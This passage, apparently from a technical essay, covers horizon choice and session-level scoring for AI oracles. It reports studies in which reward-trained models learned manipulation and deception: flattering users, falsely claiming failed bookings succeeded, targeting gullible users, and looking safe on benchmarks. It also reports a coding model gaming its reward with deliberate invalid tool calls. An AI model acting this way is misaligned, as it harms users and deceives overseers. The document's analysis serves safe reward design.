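For most oracles the bound is too loose to be useful. Suppose the highest score for an answer is 1 and the true discount factor is 0.9, so a perfect session is worth 10. Per-question scoring could lose up to 9, which is everything after the first answer, and training with γ = 0.6 could lose up to 7.5. In the physics example, the oracle trained at 0.6 still learns to ask the clarifying question. It passes up the hint and the steering, which have net values of 0.29 and 0.60 at the true discount factor. The bound counts both as losses because it measures value by total score. But the student is better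 off without the steering, so even an exact calculation of lost score would overstate the help she loses.

Other results depend on the structure of the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of the rewards and of the effects of actions that limit the loss from shallow planning when the planner has an accurate model. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses one such property, the extent to which actions affect what happens next, to tighten a bound for inaccurate models. Applying this to an oracle means measuring how much its answers change later questions.

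### When a shorter horizon improves performance

Training with a shorter horizon can improve results even by the designer's own measure. In Tetris, every completed line is worth the same whenever it comes, so the true discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer trained a program with several discount factors (γ) and always counted its lines without a discount. It completed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

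Petrik and Scherrer attribute this to errors in the program's estimates of future value. A high γ lets errors about distant positions build up. Standard bounds on these errors grow quickly as γ approaches 1, but they show that the bounds greatly exaggerate the real errors, so they offer a second explanation. Tetris gives a reward only when a line is complete, on average once every two and a half pieces, while the program makes estimation errors at every move. Lowering γ can therefore remove more error than value.

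Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study planners that learn how the world works from limited data. Suppose the planner has seen the result of every action n times in every situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

R · (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SAP/δ) / 2n)

S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. P is the number of policies that could be best at that γ, given the rewards. The left-hand term is the loss from not looking far enough ahead, and it falls as γ rises. The right-hand term is the loss from mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones, and it grows with γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² alone is 25 times as large at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.5.

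P also grows with γ. At γ = 0 the planner takes the highest immediate reward whatever follows, so P is 1 unless there are ties. As γ increases, more policies could be best, depending on what each action leads to. With ten situations and two actions, P can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When data is limited, the planner then has many more chances to choose a policy that only looks good.

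Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.7. They found the same pattern in a larger problem where a program simulated possible futures before each move. An intermediate depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

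For an oracle, the model of what happens next is the user simulator, or the critic that estimates the value of each turn. A designer who relies on a crude simulator therefore has a reason to keep the horizon short even if steering is no concern. Wu and colleagues chose a two-turn window partly to reduce simulation, and errors in the simulated user's later replies would be another reason for a short window. The theorem applies only by analogy, since it covers planners that list every situation, which nobody can do for conversations. The argument also gives no special protection against steering, because if the simulator accurately reproduces people's weaknesses, the bound favours a longer horizon, and the oracle gets more reward for exploiting them.

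### Choosing from measured delays

A designer can set M or γ by measuring when answers pay off, for help and steering separately.

1. **Find the conflicts.** Swap replies in recorded sessions, as in the search for conflicts in research help. Include clarifying questions, hints and planted examples of steering.
2. **Measure the delays.** Continue both versions with the user simulator, but record the difference in score at each later question separately. The hint in the physics example would give −0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.0.
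3. **Separate help from steering.** Have blind graders compare the finished sessions with what the questioner needed.
4. **Calculate the thresholds.** For each reply, find the values of M and γ at which its later gains exceed its cost. Try combinations of the two as well.
5. **Compare settings.** Work out what share of the helpful replies and what share of the steering each setting would reward, weighted by how much they help or harm the questioner.

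The second step can easily miss steering, because steering's gains may be small and spread over many questions. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the designer runs each version 100 times. The difference at any one question then has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gain of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The same gain on each of five later questions is easier to detect when the scores are added up, because the total gain is 0.25 and its standard error is about 0.09 if the errors are independent.

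The table shows invented results for the fifth step, using a cut-off without a discount.

| M | Helpful replies rewarded | Steering rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 4% |
| 2 | 70% | 7% |
| 4 | 78% | 31% |
| 6 | 86% | 58% |

Raising M from 1 to 2 rewards another 15% of the helpful replies and another 3% of the steering. Raising it again to 4 rewards only another 8% of the helpful replies but another 24% of the steering. Unless the late help is unusually valuable, this designer should probably choose M = 2 and use forecasts for the helpful replies it leaves out.

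If there is little steering at any setting, the designer can lengthen the window M until the graders see no further improvement. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an effective planning window, the smallest number of steps an agent must consider for its choices to be the best over the whole task, but nobody can calculate this for real conversations.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and testing the resulting policy on another. In their experiments this came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data, although they warn that a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are. They judge each γ by its total reward, but successful steering also raises that total, so an oracle's designer should keep the split and judge each γ by the graders' results instead.

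The designer should then train copies at the chosen setting and at the settings on either side of it, and run the steering test on all of them with real questioners. This is needed because the delays came from an untrained oracle and a simulated user, and a trained oracle may find ways to steer that nobody planted. Tracking the scores of single answers also helps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), training a coding agent on the reward for whole attempts raised that reward by 0.331, while the average score of its individual steps fell by 0.097. A similar fall may mean the oracle is giving lower-scoring answers now to improve later ones, or that it has begun to steer, so the designer can use such falls to choose which sessions to read.

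If steering appears, shortening the horizon may remove it. Farquhar and colleagues started one Camera Dropbox agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA at the shortest horizon. The agent stopped blocking the camera and went back to delivering one box.

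## Scoring a whole session at once

A designer can also reward the whole session instead of single answers, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues did with their tutors. Nobody then has to choose a horizon within the session or forecast what an answer will lead to. But any plan that raises the final score earns credit, including one that works by changing the questioner.

### A batch of questions that nobody reads

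In one case a shared score is as safe as separate ones. The counterfactual oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke earns reward only in rounds where an automatic system hides its answers. It can answer m questions in one such round for the reward

R = I · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

I is 1 if the system hides the answers and 0 if people read them. Each F is a quantity the operators want to know, such as a share price in three months, and each o is the oracle's estimate. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score when the estimate equals the expected value of F. Because nobody reads a hidden answer, o₁ can't change F₂ or the score for o₂. The oracle therefore maximises the total by getting each answer right separately, and the same answers score best as under per-question scoring.

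A shared score can also reward two parts of an answer together. Suppose the operators want to know which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome and states a probability o. One suitable rule gives 2o − o² if the outcome occurs and −o² if it doesn't. If the named outcome has a true probability of 0.6, the oracle does best by stating 0.6, which earns 0.36 on average. Naming an outcome with a true probability of 0.3 earns at most 0.09 on average. The rule therefore rewards both choosing the most likely outcome and stating its probability honestly.

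This safety depends on writing every question in advance. Nobody reads answer 1 during a hidden round, so nobody can base question 2 on it. A follow-up question from the oracle, such as whether the laptop dies while plugged in, would be useless because the owner would never see it. The operators may start a second oracle once the first has shut down, but the two share no reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke still warn against asking a second oracle the same question after a hidden round. The first oracle could predict that people will read the second one's answer, and the first oracle's estimate would then no longer describe a world without any oracle's influence.

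A batch therefore keeps the protection of per-question scoring but recovers none of the help that comes from conversation.

### What an interactive session recovers

Once people read the answers and reply, a shared score can reward help that takes several turns. Suppose the judge of the laptop conversation checks only whether the laptop works in the end, and scores the session 1 or 0. Sessions succeed 90% of the time when they open with the clarifying question and 60% of the time when they open with a guess. The question therefore gets an average credit of 0.9 and the guess 0.6, so training favours asking. A hint that helps the user five questions later gets credit in the same way.

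A session score can also distinguish the clarifying question from the steering in the mortgage conversation, which no discount factor can do. If the judge scores whether the man can now choose a mortgage, the steered conversation gets 0. This advantage depends on what the judge measures, and it disappears if the judge scores how content he is instead.

A session score is a weak signal, however. When a session succeeds, a careless fourth answer gets as much credit as the question that solved the problem, and training can distinguish them only by averaging over many sessions. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 90%, training needs about 30 sessions of each kind; for a rise from 60% to 62%, it needs more than 9,000. A session score can therefore teach an oracle the few replies that decide the outcome, but it gives little guidance on the rest.

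### Earning the score without helping

An oracle scored on whole sessions can steer the questioner in three ways. Within a session, an early answer can prepare her to accept an easier or worse result later. Between sessions, the oracle can exploit what it remembers about her or, if return visits count toward the score, leave her with a reason to come back. If the score measures how she feels or how long she stays, the oracle can raise both without giving her what she came for.

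In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, to win the approval of simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a temptation, such as gambling | 1 | To encourage users who would approve |
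| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice: a user is unsure about a risky action, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the harms so that the user goes ahead |

A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over the conversation. They treated every reply in the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as a good example and every reply in the bottom sixteenth as a bad one. Each reply was therefore judged by the score of its whole session, although in two settings the session was a single reply. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed it.

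Real users differ, so Williams and colleagues next made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It recognised gameable users from a profile in its prompt, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model still learned that users who liked red would approve.

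### Whether per-question scoring would have helped

Setting γ to 0 would not have prevented the targeting of the 2%, because each therapy conversation had only one reply, so the score for the session was the score for that reply. The same is true of the political flattery. In the booking setting, a lie about the ticket raised the rating of the answer that contained it, so per-question scoring would have rewarded the lie too.

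Setting γ = 0 could have made more difference to the advice on risky actions. A simulated user who went ahead had a good experience and could then give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Averaging the ratings credited the first reply with this later rise, which γ = 0 would have prevented. But the first reply also had its own rating, and the results don't show how much that rating and the later ones each contributed.

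In one follow-up test, all the therapy users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their reactions. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Per-question scoring (γ = 0) would give the first reply no reward for drawing out a sign of weakness. But the model could still notice the sign and exploit it in the second reply, because it would still see the transcript.

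Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. For now, their study is strong evidence that using approval as the score is dangerous, but it only weakly indicates how much danger longer sessions add.

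They built the settings to show that such behaviour can emerge, and they don't claim to measure how common it would be. They acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but such platforms may also attract more vulnerable users.

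### Why the remedies had mixed results

Williams and colleagues tried adding conversations from standard safety datasets to the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the model scored better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so it looked safer than it was. The model trained with 2% gameable users did no worse on these tests than the original model, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

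A second remedy used another language model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the veto worked best in every setting. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judges recognised most harmful replies about therapy and politics but often missed the subtler ones about bookings and risky actions.

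Scoring a result would have changed the incentive more directly. The table compares three endings to a failed booking by the ratings the simulated users tended to give and by two checks a designer could add.

| Ending | User's rating | Does a ticket exist? | Does she know whether she has one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reports the error | Low | No | Yes |
| The model claims success | High | No | No |
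| The model talks her out of booking | Higher than for the error | No | Yes |

If the score depends only on whether a ticket exists, all three endings earn 0, so training no longer favours the lie but doesn't discourage it either. Checking what the user believes against the airline's records makes the lie score lowest. Reporting the error and talking her out of the trip still earn the same score, so a designer who wants an honest report has to reward it separately.

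### Signals from return visits and later messages

A company might count return visits to reward benefits that outlast the session, but people come back when their problem isn't solved as well as when they're satisfied. Suppose a full repair of the laptop scores 1.0 and leads to a return visit within the week 10% of the time, while a partial repair scores 0.7 and leads to one 60% of the time. If a return visit adds b to the reward, the partial repair gets a higher average reward once b exceeds 0.6.

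*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses such signals. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement, and its process rewarded engagement over three lengths of time.

The reinforcement learning held the earlier conversation fixed and trained only the final response, using a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would find more engaging. To select examples for another stage of training, the team also used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. Finally, the team compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day trial on randomly assigned users. The trial measured breadth, which rose when users were active in more periods of the week, and depth, which was the total activity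 of users who were active at all.

Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. These measures count activity, so they don't distinguish people who enjoy the conversations from people who wish they could stop. The reinforcement learning gave each reply credit only for itself, but the weekly trials formed an outer loop that favoured versions people returned to, much like OpenAI's choice among versions of GPT-4o. Such a loop can revive the incentive to steer, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Nie and colleagues don't report a test for steering, so their results don't show whether this happened at Meta.

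The weekly trials also revealed a problem with scoring single replies. By the reward model's scores, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, which was unusually high, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the trial, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now aims to keep that win rate below 65%. A slower measure can therefore reveal errors in a faster one, but it corrects the model only towards what the slower measure counts.

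A coding assistant offers a more concrete result to score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on real users' reactions. Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is better evidence of help than returning the next day, though people also keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

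Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. A high rate of clarifying questions can therefore result from a faulty score as well as from better help.

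Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulations, and that optimizing a reward that captures what users want must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet, because even real users are easy to fool when they can't see a failure, such as a booking that didn't go through. Cursor now gets most feedback within an hour of an edit, and plans to learn from tasks that run for several hours. The team expects feedback on these tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome.

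### A slow learner and a fast one

A session score can train a separate learner instead of the one that chooses individual replies. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses two learners. The fast learner chooses each reply and learns from immediate scores. The slow learner chooses a setting for the fast one and learns from a score that arrives after a whole conversation or even weeks later. Examples of these delayed scores include weekly returns and subscription renewals.

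In their conversation experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model talked for five turns with a simulated user, either a child who wanted to avoid harmful content or an expert who wanted accurate content. The fast learner maximised a weighted sum of a harmlessness score and a helpfulness score. The slow learner received a description of the user and gave one score a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After the five turns, a larger model marked the user as satisfied or not.

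Choosing the weights for each user satisfied users more than using the same weights for everyone. Each fixed set of weights suited only one kind of user. Rastogi and colleagues also found that replies that seemed acceptable individually could still spoil the conversation, so maximising the single-turn scores did worse.

This design appeals for an oracle because the session score influences only one choice, made before the conversation begins. The fast learner receives only the score for its own reply, so training can't reward it for a thin mortgage answer that leads to an easy next question. The slow learner, like the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick from a short list. It could still learn to prefer whichever setting produces the most flattery, if flattery raises satisfaction. It also recovers only part of the lost help, because it could learn that beginners benefit from an oracle that asks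 more questions, but not which question to ask.

The division also saves scarce data. In a constructed example with 50 quantities to learn, the fast learner learns 49 of them, so the slow learner needs 98% fewer delayed scores. The total data needed, including the fast learner's, still falls by 88%.

The conversation experiment is an easy test, since the slow learner only had to match two kinds of user with two settings. The theory also assumes that earlier answers don't affect later questions, so it leaves out the influence that makes steering possible. Rastogi and colleagues expect that the method can be extended beyond this assumption.

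### Designing a session score

The designer should record the questioner's goal before the session starts. The booking model that talked users out of travelling would then have failed, because the recorded goal was a ticket. This rule makes it harder to change goals midway, though people often discover what they want by asking. The analyst at the school district might learn halfway through that ventilation matters more than filters. She could open a new session with a new goal, but the designer would still have to decide how to score the old one. Dropping it would encourage the oracle to change people's minds whenever a task looked hard, much as Composer broke its requests when failures didn't count. Scoring it as a failure would penalize the oracle even when the analyst had made an honest discovery. An outside grader could decide whether she had made one or the oracle had steered her away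 from a hard task, but would have to read the transcript.

The score should measure a result that the oracle can't redefine. A working laptop qualifies, and so does the pupil's test on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Satisfaction doesn't qualify, because the oracle can raise it by lowering people's expectations. Results take longer to collect and cost more, and some sessions never produce one. It may take years to learn whether the man chose the right mortgage. A service that trains only on sessions with clear results will also learn little about the others.

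A penalty for each turn discourages needless questions and reduces what the oracle gains by keeping people talking. If success scores 1 and each turn subtracts 0.05, a question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. The clarifying question about the laptop is well worth asking, since it raises the chance from 60% to 90%. But the penalty also trains the oracle to abandon hard cases. If four more turns would give a 15% chance of success, they subtract 0.20 and add 0.15 on average, so training favours giving up. A smaller penalty for difficult tasks would help, provided that someone other than the oracle judges the difficulty in advance.

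Finally, the designer should clear the oracle's memory when the session ends and give its answers no credit for anything that happens afterwards. Clearing the memory makes it harder to exploit a user's known weaknesses, and cutting off the credit removes the reward for preparing her for the next visit. Neither step changes what she remembers, and a vulnerable user may reveal her vulnerability again within two turns. Clearing the memory also inconveniences everyone who returns, because a patient has to mention her penicillin allergy again and a tutor can't build on last week's lesson. A short note that the user writes and controls would restore much of this convenience but also some of the risk, since the model could pick out its targets by favourite colour alone when colour and vulnerability were correlated.
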